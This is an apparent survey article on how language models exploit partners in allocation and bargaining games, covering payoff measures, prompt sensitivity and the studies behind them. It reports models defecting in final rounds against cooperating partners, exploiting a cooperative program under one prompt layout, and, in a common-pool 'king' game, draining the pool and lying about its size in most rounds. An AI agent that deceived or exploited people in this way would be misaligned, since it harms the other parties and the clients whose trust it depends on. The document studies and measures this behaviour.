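# Exploitative behaviour of large language models in allocation and bargaining games

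## The games and what counts as exploitation

In allocation and bargaining games, players divide money, respond to offers or draw on a shared resource, and the rules fix what each player earns for every combination of choices. Economists have run these games with human subjects for about seventy years. Researchers now run them with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, because companies have begun to let these models buy and negotiate for people. Much of this work concerns exploitation, which means gaining at another player's expense by using an opportunity created by the rules or by the other player's cooperation.

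*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a clear example of exploitation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro played ten-round games against simple fixed programs. In each round, every player chose either to cooperate, which helped the group, or to defect, which benefited that player but left the group worse off. The prompt stated the number of rounds. Through round nine, the model cooperated more often than not. In round ten, when the other players could no longer respond to a defection, it never cooperated.

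The last move is not obviously exploitative, because the opponent was a program, no rule forbade the move, and a client might have wanted it. Judging such cases requires knowing what the rules allow and what a purely selfish player would do under them.

### Six games and their selfish solutions

The standard predictions assume that each player cares only about its own payoff and expects the same of everyone else.

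In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, say 100 tokens, and the other must accept the split. A selfish dictator keeps all 100. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) point out in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* that a gift in a game played only once suggests some motive other than self-interest, since the recipient cannot retaliate.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split of the 100 tokens, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder prefers 1 token to none and accepts, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 99. The responder can punish a low offer only because rejecting it leaves the proposer with nothing too. Chan and colleagues used a variant that removes this punishment, since the proposer keeps their share whether or not the responder accepts. They wrote their games as short stories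 and found it very hard to explain why the proposer's money should also vanish.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's main version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player gets 5 points rather than 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 by defecting against a defector, so a selfish player defects whatever the other does. Two selfish players therefore get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

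The general form replaces these numbers with letters. A lone defector earns T (for "temptation") and the cooperator it exploits earns S (for "sucker"), while two cooperators earn R ("reward") each and two defectors earn P ("punishment") each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also imposes an older second condition, 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the best outcome for the pair. Affonso's set of games includes a "harsh" version that fails this condition, because the lone defector gets 7, so T + S is 7 while 2R is 6. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points each per round, more than the 3 that steady cooperators get. Defection in the harsh version therefore does not always harm the pair, but Affonso's pooled cooperation rates include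 that version.

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The public goods game is a larger one. Suppose four players each hold 10 tokens, and every token contributed to a common pot returns half a token to each of them. Each token contributed loses the contributor half a token and gives the other three 1.5 between them, so the prediction for selfish players is that they contribute nothing. Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone contributes everything, but only 10 if nobody contributes. A free-rider, who contributes nothing but still shares in the pot, ends with 25 when the other three contribute everything, and they end with 15 each.

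In a common-pool game, players take from a shared stock rather than contribute to one. Affonso's version has a stock of 100 units from which each player can harvest up to 50, and if the total harvest exceeds 70, the resource collapses and everyone gets nothing. Two players can safely take 35 each, and a player who expects the other to take only 20 can take 50, but if both take 50, both get nothing. Selfish players take as much as they can without exceeding the limit, given what they expect others to take, which puts them at the edge of collapse. The entry on economic games in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, uses the familiar term "tragedy of the commons" for what happens when access is free and players don't restrain themselves.

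The last game is the trust game. An investor with 10 tokens sends any part of them to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends all 10, the trustee holds 30 and could return 15, leaving both better off. But a selfish trustee would return nothing, so a selfish investor, expecting this, keeps all 10 tokens and the extra 20 are never created.

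### Backward induction

When players meet repeatedly, a player who defects can lose future cooperation. Whether that threat deters selfish players depends on whether the game has a known end.

In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two selfish players will both defect in round ten, whatever has happened before, because no rounds follow it. Both know this in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is called backward induction. The players end up with 10 points each, when steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

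According to Affonso, people cooperate in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but less as the game goes on, and cooperation typically settles between 10% and 20% in the final round. One explanation is that players are selfish but unsure how the other will play. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) recounts how Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that even a very small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) can sustain cooperation until the last few rounds. A selfish player then has a reason to build a reputation for playing tit-for-tat and to abandon the strategy near the end.

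Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 27 + 5 = 32 points against a tit-for-tat program, which ends with 27. No other sequence of moves earns as much, so Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the best possible reply to one of the programs it met.

### What people do

Human dictators give away about 28% of the sum on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's work in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception: contrary to Engel's result, it matters whether the dictator may also take money from the recipient.

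Offers rise when the recipient can reject them. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% of the pot, with responders rejecting 16.2% of offers. Average offers in single studies ranged from 26% in Peru to 51% in Japan. Oosterbeek and colleagues write that proposers' behaviour is usually explained as a mixture of some taste for fairness and fear of rejection. The fear is well founded, since Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, notes that people often reject offers below about 30% of the pot.

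Affonso cites a mean contribution of 37.7% of the endowment in public goods games, from Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis, *Linear Public Goods Experiments*. Affonso also reports that investors in trust games send about half of what they have and trustees return about 37% of the tripled amount. An investor who sends 5 of 10 tokens on those terms gets back 5.55, a gain of only 0.55 tokens.

The prisoner's dilemma has the least stable baseline. Affonso uses a mean of about 37% cooperation in one-shot games, taken from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. But the rate depends heavily on the payoffs. Charness and colleagues had 348 people play just once, with the reward for mutual cooperation set at $3, $4, $5 or $6 and everything else fixed. Cooperation was 23% at $3, 34% at $4, 51% at $5 and 60% at $6.

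Researchers disagree about why people defect. Mengel found that an index of risk, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a lone cooperator loses, best explains cooperation in one-shot games. In an article for LSE Business Review, she concluded that people usually fail to cooperate more from worry about being exploited than from greed. Gächter and colleagues repeated her analysis on the 36 of her 73 one-shot and random-matching games that also satisfy 2R > T + S, and the effect of risk was no longer significant. In their own two experiments, temptation lowered cooperation and risk made no significant difference. A single defection therefore does not show whether a person meant to exploit the other player or to avoid being exploited, and there is no reason to think a model's motive is easier to infer.

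These figures are a rough benchmark for models. Oosterbeek and colleagues included only studies with real money at stake, whereas a language model plays for points it cannot spend. The 37% also comes from one-shot games, while the model figures Affonso compares it with come largely from ten-round games, in which even a selfish player may have reason to cooperate for a while.

### Self-interest, hard bargaining and exploitation

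Not all self-interested play is exploitation. For example, a player who defects against a program that always defects gets 1 point instead of 0 without taking advantage of anyone's good faith.

Hard bargaining for a client need not be exploitation either. An agent that offers 30 of 100 tokens in an ultimatum game is trying to win 70 for the person it represents, but the responder can refuse and leave the client with nothing. This power to refuse makes the offer tough rather than exploitative, though the power is weaker in practice if the responder misunderstands the stakes.

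Exploitation takes a different form when the partner has already given something up, because the player takes advantage of the partner's own cooperation. A trustee who keeps all 30 tokens profits from the investor's trust, and so does a player who defects in round ten on someone who has cooperated for nine rounds.

In other cases the rules themselves allow the exploitation, and the victim need not have trusted anyone. Examples are the dictator game, where the victim is the recipient, and the diner's dilemma, which Affonso also ran, where a group splits a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs 5 and is worth 5 to the diner; an expensive one costs 15 and is worth 12. In a party of four, ordering the expensive dish brings the diner 7 more in enjoyment, adds 2.5 to the diner's own share of the bill and adds 7.5 to what the other three pay. Someone dining alone would pay the full 10 extra,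 and so would not order it. Ordering the expensive dish is within the rules, so it is not cheating, whereas altering the bill would be. Defecting in the last round of a game exploits both trust and the rules, since it requires a partner who still cooperates and a rule that ends the game before the partner can respond.

Affonso argues that how hard a model bargains is independent of whether it exploits cooperative partners, because the share that models demanded when bargaining with one another stayed between 32% and 51% regardless of how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The evidence is limited, since those matches cover 16 mostly cheaper models and leave out the frontier models that cooperated most. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, demanded 32% to 41%, and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that the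 two traits are related.

A model can also fail by being too generous. Unlike a person who gives a stranger 28 of 100 tokens, a purchasing agent that does so gives away its client's money. If the agent pays 60 for something the seller would have sold for 40, it has given the seller 20 of the client's money without asking. An agent that keeps cooperating with a constant defector ends ten rounds with 0 points against the defector's 50. A high cooperation rate may therefore reflect fairness to the other side or neglect of one's own, and a game without a client cannot distinguish the two. Affonso's prompts addressed the model simply as a player in a game with another player.

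### Populations and kinds of model

A single match between two players is weak evidence of what happens when thousands of agents meet. Researchers use the word "population" in two senses, both referring to a set of agents whose play they study as a group.

Games between copies of the same model are called self-play, and games between different models are called cross-play. In self-play, the agents tend to make similar choices, so a habit that does little harm in one agent, such as taking slightly too much from a common pool, can ruin the group when every agent has it.

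In the other use, the population is a mix of models or strategies, and those that earn more become more common. With the payoffs above and ten-round matches, tit-for-tat earns 30 against itself and 9 against a constant defector, which earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another defector. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more on average once it makes up more than about 6% of the population. A player that follows tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth earns 32 against tit-for-tat and 28 against itself, while tit-for-tat earns 30 and 27 against the same two opponents. The late defector therefore spreads from any starting share, and once it has taken over, every player earns 28 per match instead of 30.

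The kind of model also matters. A base model has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Post-training then uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers train a reasoning model, such as DeepSeek R1, to work through a problem in text before it answers.

Each stage of training could plausibly shape play. Textbooks print the selfish solutions to all the famous games, and Teo proposes that models retrieve these solutions from their training text, whereas humans have to work them out with limited reasoning ability. Teo describes tests of this idea but has not run them. It also does not easily explain the 48-fold spread in cooperation that Affonso found across 25 models, since all of them were presumably trained on similar textbooks. Affonso attributes the spread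 to differences in post-training between companies, but grants that observational data cannot establish the cause. Earlier evidence weakly supports this explanation. Chan and colleagues found that among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, those post-trained to follow instructions chose more cooperative-looking actions as they grew larger, while the others changed little with size. However, the scenarios in that study varied in quality, and in the worst case judges accepted 85% of the faulty prisoner's dilemmas as sound.

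## How exploitation is measured

Experimenters can't observe motives, so they have to judge from moves and payoffs whether one player exploited another. Researchers mostly use six measures, which can give different results for the same ten rounds of play.

### The measures

In games that divide a sum, the simplest measure is the share of the total that the divider keeps. A dictator who gives away 28 of 100 tokens keeps 72%. This share is harder to interpret in the ultimatum game, because fairness and fear of rejection can both raise an offer.

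The lowest offer a responder will accept measures how much a proposer can exploit it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models directly for this figure. GPT-4o answered $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs. This matches the prediction for a selfish responder and would let a proposer keep $99.

Other researchers record which offers a model rejects. This can fail in self-play, because a model that always offers half never receives a low offer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that seven of nine models never faced an offer between 30 and 40 points out of 100, the range that mattered for the test. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each, to find the offer at which each model starts to accept.

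The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. Defecting against a defector exploits nobody, but it lowers the rate as much as defecting against a cooperator does. Researchers therefore also measure how often a player cooperates after the partner has cooperated and after the partner has defected. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. A model could match either average even if its choices did not depend on its partner's.

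Splitting the rate by the partner's last move can still mislead. If two copies of a model cooperate throughout from habit, each one's cooperation always follows the other's and looks like a response to it. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separate habit from response by using both players' last moves. Let p(CD) be the probability that a player cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and define p(CC), p(DC) and p(DD) in the same way. Then:

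reciprocity = ½[p(CC) + p(DC)] − ½[p(CD) + p(DD)]

persistence = ½[p(CC) + p(CD)] − ½[p(DC) + p(DD)]

Reciprocity measures how closely a player follows its partner's last move, and persistence measures how closely it repeats its own. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence, and a player who only repeats its own last move scores the reverse. Han and colleagues tested five commercial models in self-play and found more persistence than reciprocity in all five, though the difference was modest in Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3 235B had negative reciprocity, meaning it cooperated more after its partner had defected than after it had cooperated.

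The last two measures compare payoffs. The payoff gap is a player's total payoff minus the partner's. The partner's loss is what the partner would have earned if both had always cooperated, minus what the partner actually earned.

### Ten rounds against tit-for-tat

In the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a player and a tit-for-tat partner would each earn 30 by cooperating in every round.

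Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects only in round ten finishes with 32 points to its partner's 27. A player who always defects wins round one by 5 to 0, then both players get 1 point per round and finish with 14 and 9. If a player defects only in round one, tit-for-tat retaliates in round two, which cancels the gain, and both finish with 29.

| Player defects | Own total | Tit-for-tat's total | Payoff gap | Cooperation rate | Partner's loss |
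|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in round ten | 32 | 27 | 5 | 90% | 3 |
| In every round | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0% | 21 |
| Only in round one | 29 | 29 | 0 | 90% | 1 |

The payoff gap is the same for the last-round defector and the constant defector, although the constant defector lowers its partner's payoff by seven times as much. Against tit-for-tat, the gap is always 0 or 5, depending only on the player's final move, because tit-for-tat can retaliate against every defection except one in the last round.

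The cooperation rate separates those two players, but it is 90% for both the last-round defector, who came out ahead, and the first-round defector, who did not. The partner's loss measures the harm but not whether the player profited from it. Compared with steady cooperation, the last-round defector gains 2 points and its partner loses 3, which is exploitation in the full sense. The constant defector does more harm, since its partner loses 21 points, but it also loses 16 points itself and gains only a lead over its partner.

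No single measure of exploitation is enough. A useful report gives both players' payoffs, compares them with those from mutual cooperation, and includes how often the model defected on a partner who had just cooperated. Some experiments need further measures, such as how often a model breaks a promise when doing so would raise its payoff, how well a strategy written as code performs against rivals, or how much an opponent trained to find a model's weaknesses can take from it.

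### Three yardsticks

Whether keeping 72% is exploitative depends on the standard of comparison. Researchers use the selfish prediction, the average human, and what people consider appropriate.

An equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, is an exact prediction of selfish play, but distance from it is a poor guide to exploitation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) measured how far two players' choice frequencies were from the nearest equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the distance is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. The paper also tested matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. In some games the distance was 0 but the same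 player won every round, because the loser alternated predictably and never adapted. The paper warns that closeness to equilibrium is not evidence of safety.

Comparing a model with people shows whether it behaves typically. Bin Tareaf compared twelve small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with human averages in dictator and ultimatum games. A model had to come within 5 percentage points of the average to count as a match. None matched people as dictators, and one matched them as proposers. The result can also depend on when behaviour is measured. In a public goods game, eight of eleven models started near the human contribution of half the endowment, but none was near the human level by round ten. People's contributions usually fall, but seven models' contributions rose. Matching people does not show that a model is fair, and the human averages come overwhelmingly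 from Western samples.

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured what people consider appropriate. They showed 1,153 people in the UK all eleven ways to split £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half read that a person made the split, and half read that a language model made it on a person's behalf. Participants rated each split on a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what participants thought others would say as well as their own opinions.

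The equal split received the highest average rating in both groups. People rated the model's choice lower than a person's identical choice whenever the recipient got between £0 and £7. The difference was 0.10 at £0, peaked at 0.21 at £4, and was 0.20 at the equal split. It was not significant when the recipient got £8 or more.

Niszczota and Antoniou then asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. People rated rejection by a model acting for someone about as acceptable as rejection by a person. They found it more appropriate to reject an offer when a model made it, but the difference was significant only for offers of 6 or more out of 10, not for the low offers where exploitation is the concern. Across the two experiments, people therefore judged stingy models more harshly than stingy humans only when the recipient could not refuse,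 although the experiments also differed in country and in what participants rated.

The assessment of a model that gives away half depends on the benchmark. The model gives up 50 tokens more than a selfish player would and 22 more than the average person, and its choice is the one people consider most appropriate. These comparisons don't show whether the model served its client, because Niszczota and Antoniou asked about social appropriateness, not what the person who delegated the decision would want.

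### How much the prompt matters

A measure of a model's character should not change much when only the presentation of the game changes. Often it does.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that developers usually put before the user's message. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran a dictator game with eight models under eight system prompts, using ten wordings of the task and ten runs of each. Most models tended towards an equal split throughout. Short prompts mostly changed little, but a long one written for DeepSeek made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini was also far more generous when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". The paper plots these shifts without giving effect sizes, and it inconsistently lists Llama 3 both among the models that became more generous and among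 those that system prompts did not significantly change.

A prompt's layout can affect agents' behaviour more than its content. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff. They wrote this instruction as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table, and ran each version 30 times. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the prose. Changing the layout shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

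Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against a program that always cooperates. The model earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 is the largest difference possible. The model must therefore have exploited the program in essentially every round with the table and in essentially none with the prose.

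The names of the moves can also affect cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had copies of Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B play 50 rounds, and all three cooperated every time when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the moves were called "Circle" and "Square", cooperation averaged 52%, 36% and 47%. Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the options, which lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. These are extreme cases. Only 8 of the 71 cosmetic changes that Bin Tareaf could test had a significant effect, compared with 56 of 111 changes to content, such as giving the agents a selfish personality. But an experimenter who tests only one version cannot know whether a cosmetic change would alter the result.

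A different cover story can also change the result. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that, across three models and four games, cooperation is 31 points higher when the game is about sharing with friends than when it is about business. The estimate is based on rates reconstructed from earlier publications, with a cautious 30% reduction, rather than on new games.

Agents using software often encounter forms with a value already filled in. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested such defaults in a game where four players each take up to 30 tokens from a common pool, which collapses if they take more than 92 in total. One default was 26, which is not the recommended choice under any strategy. If all four players followed it, they would take 104 tokens and the pool would collapse.

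Qwen3.5-9B chose the default of 26 with probability 27% when it was described as pre-selected but changeable, and 90% when it was described as pre-filled, to keep or replace. When the model was invited to select whatever number it preferred, the probability was 0%. For GPT-5.4, the probability rose from 27% with the first wording to 88% with the second. Averaged over seven models and six default values, a default raised the probability of its own number by 42 percentage points with the most permissive wording and by 70 with the pre-filled wording. In a second game, where players contribute to a shared project, the corresponding increases were 15 and 43 points. A model that appears to overharvest may therefore just be accepting the default.

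### Payoff scale, language and answer format

Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so it should not affect how the models play. Five models played 10,000 games in five languages. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, and each agent was instructed to be either cooperative or selfish.

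Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the scale. The range was 44% to 68% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 68% to 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 40% to 49% for Qwen3 235B and 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the models often moved in opposite directions, their average varied by only 15 percentage points, which hid most of the effect. An earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), also found opposite trends, with GPT-4o becoming more selfish as payoffs shrank and Mistral Large defecting more as they grew.

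Within each model, the scale effect was roughly twice as large in some languages as in others. Language itself may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but included an instruction to maximise a reward.

A more basic doubt is whether the models understood which option was selfish. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the personality instruction to be selfish than under the one to be cooperative, and for Qwen3 the difference was 91 points. Claude and Gemini responded in the expected direction at larger payoff scales, but Qwen3 and Grok did not at any scale. Some models may have misread the options, in which case their cooperation rate partly measures confusion. Han and colleagues checked that their scoring matched the intended game, but they acknowledge that this does not show that the models understood it.

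The answer format also affects the results. Wang and colleagues compared open answers with a choice from 21 listed amounts, across four models and five decisions: dividing a sum in a dictator game, proposing and responding in an ultimatum game, contributing to a public good, and gambling. The format significantly changed 55% of the results (11 of 20). Assigning a persona, such as an occupation or an age, changed 36%.

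### Games that models may remember

Bin Tareaf ran the kind of test Teo had proposed, using altered games to see whether models respond to the payoffs or reproduce play from their training data. In the altered ultimatum game, responders received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so they should have rejected offers below 40 and accepted those above.

Rejecting an offer earned a model 40 points, so the threshold that maximized its score was 40. Of twelve models, only a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Its threshold matched the one usually reported for humans, about a third of the total. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. An average rejection rate can make such a model look forgiving when it is not responding to the payoffs at all.

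Bin Tareaf also altered the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more points in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds even though defection earned fewer points. Last-round defection therefore does not prove that a model is responding to the payoffs, since it may have learned from its training text that players defect at the end. The models tested were all small, and larger ones may calculate better.

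### Which comparisons survive

Small samples add further uncertainty. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested three wordings of one bluffing game on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, with ten games per condition. If five of ten games show a behaviour, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 19% to 81%. Running more games reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in all 100 dictator games that Wang and colleagues ran with their standard prompt, which leaves almost no statistical uncertainty about its behaviour under that prompt but doesn't show what it would give under a different one.

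Comparisons between models are sound when every model sees the same prompt, as *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* argues, but they may hold only for that prompt. Some hold more widely. In the results from Han and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 at every payoff scale. Its lowest rate was 68%, while their highest were 45% and 49%. Grok 4.20, however, was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. Most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested tended to split evenly in dictator games across the system prompts, amounts and units in the study. But Montero-Porras and colleagues could not sort models into those that follow defaults and those that resist them, because several switched groups when one sentence changed.

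Affonso reports a 48-fold spread in cooperation between 25 models. The word "cooperate" cannot explain the spread, because Affonso described the payoffs in words and named the options with neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F, chosen at random for each trial. Random letters do not control for layout or payoff scale, though, and a change of layout alone moved GPT-5.2's results across three-quarters of the possible range.

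## Dividing a sum when the recipient has no say

In the dictator game, the recipient can neither refuse the split nor retaliate, which makes exploitation easier than in any other game. Most language models don't take advantage of this. They usually give half, whereas people give about 28%.

### What models give

Wang and colleagues compared four models with human subjects in 2025. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave significantly more than people did, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. When the recipient could reject the offer, only Qwen still gave more than people.

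Most of the models also vary less than people do. Wang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each model's choices by the range of possible choices, then averaged the result over five decisions, including the dictator's. People scored 0.231, Llama 0.218, Qwen 0.110, GPT-4o 0.054 and DeepSeek 0.030. Under this prompt, GPT-4o always gives the recipient half, while the amount human dictators give varies.

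Einwiller and colleagues found the same tendency to give about half in a wider set of models. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku gave close to half in every condition, while Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money. Qwen2.5-7B favoured itself more often than the other models. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Wang and colleagues compared Qwen with people, not with other models. Gemini gave a larger share as the sum grew, the opposite of what people do. Each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so any misreading would have distorted that model's results.

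Giving away most of the money is not clearly better than giving half, since an agent may be dividing its client's money. Some people nevertheless expect it. In the UK experiment by Niszczota and Antoniou, about 40% of participants rated the equal split highest, whether a person or a model had made it. But nearly twice as many rated handing over the whole £10 highest when a model made the split on someone's behalf as when a person made it.

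Einwiller and colleagues list several possible reasons for the equal splits, including biases from training, a lack of self-interest, and a reliance on fairness as the safe answer, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them. If a model gives away money because it has no use for it, the gift is poor evidence of how the model will behave when it needs the money for a goal. Earlier work on GPT-3.5, which Einwiller and colleagues summarise, also reported roughly human-like play with a leaning towards fairness, but that model is now only of historical interest.

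### A king over a common pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent a dictator's power over a resource that the whole group needs. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, three "peasants" simultaneously take up to $30 each, in steps of $3. The "king" then sees what they took and can take any or all of what is left. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. Otherwise, the remainder doubles before the next round, up to $120.

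Each player's payoff for the round is

payoff = (amount taken) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4

A player who takes $3 more gains 1 from the first term and loses 0.75 from the second, a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other three loses 0.75. If nobody takes anything, all four earn 30. If the king takes the whole pool, the king earns 40 and the peasants earn nothing, so the king gains 10 and the three peasants together lose 90.

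Emptying the pool early is a mistake even for a selfish king, because it ends the game. If the peasants take nothing, the king can take $60 every round, and the remaining $60 will double to $120. The king then earns 35 per round and each peasant earns 15. The king can still empty the pool in the last round, when there are no later rounds to preserve it for. Survival through all twelve rounds, the study's main measure of cooperation, is therefore not proof that the king treated the peasants fairly.

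The rules come from an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, in which 19 groups of four people played a single round with a king. The human kings took $18.16 on average. Borah compared this with the average amount each model's king took in the first round of five runs. The table also shows how many of the five runs lasted all twelve rounds under three sets of rules: with a king, with a "boss" who also moves last but can take no more than $30, and with four equal players who choose at the same time.

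| Model | King's first-round taking | Runs survived: king | Runs survived: boss | Runs survived: equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $12.60 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | $17.40 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | $25.80 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| o4-mini | $28.80 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $60.00 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $72.60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

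The effect of unlimited power is clearest in GPT-5, which preserved the pool in every run with equal players or a boss, but whose pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average with a king. Borah tested five more models, and across all eleven the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss and 72.7% with a king. Gemini 3.1 Flash was the only other model to preserve the pool in every run with a king. Its king took about 15% of the remainder per round, while GPT-4o's took about 30%.

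The dollar amounts alone can mislead because they depend on how much the peasants left. The king played by o4-mini took only $28.80 in the first round, but over its very short games it took 90% of what remained. Its peasants had already taken more than a sustainable share. Borah also lists what the peasants left in the first round, but those figures cannot be correct as labelled, because they show Llama's peasants leaving $15 before its king took $60.

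The comparison with people also favours the models, because the human kings played only once and had no future rounds to protect. The models knew how many rounds remained, which gave even a selfish king a reason to leave something in the pool. GPT-4o took 4% less than the human average in the first round, but that does not show that its king was as considerate as a human one. In the full-length runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, as a patient selfish player would.

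Borah checked two simpler explanations for the collapses. The word "king" might prompt a model to act like a tyrant, so Borah replaced the role names with letters for two models. GPT-4o-mini still took 98% of the remainder and destroyed the pool at once, while GPT-4o still preserved it in all five runs. The models might also have been unable to work out how much was safe to take, but GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 questions testing this correctly.

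In a further version, the king announced the size of the pool before the peasants chose, and could lie about it. Across six models, the kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. GPT-4o's kings lied in every round, and its pool survived three of five runs instead of all five.

Splitting equally in the dictator game does not appear to predict restraint as a king. GPT-4o splits equally and was a fairly moderate king. But Llama 3 often gave away more than half in the experiments by Einwiller and colleagues, while the later Llama-3.3-70B took half of the original pool in its first round as king. The Llama results come from different versions and different prompts, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

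Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested the link more directly. They gave models 24 personas with different priorities and had them take 15 standard tests of preferences and play three social dilemmas. They used the choices to estimate how much weight each model put on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The weights estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas, but those estimated from one dilemma helped predict play in another. An agent's play in a game with a shared resource is therefore a more reliable guide to whether it will overuse such a resource than its answers to simple allocation questions.

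### Sharing with another agent

In the textbook game, the recipient is anonymous and never speaks, but agents at work often know which model they are dealing with and can receive requests from it. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied how models treat one another in seven such settings in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They define welfare regard as a disposition to weigh another agent's interests for that agent's own sake, whether or not it is useful to anyone else. Their experiments measure only whether a model acts as though it had this disposition.

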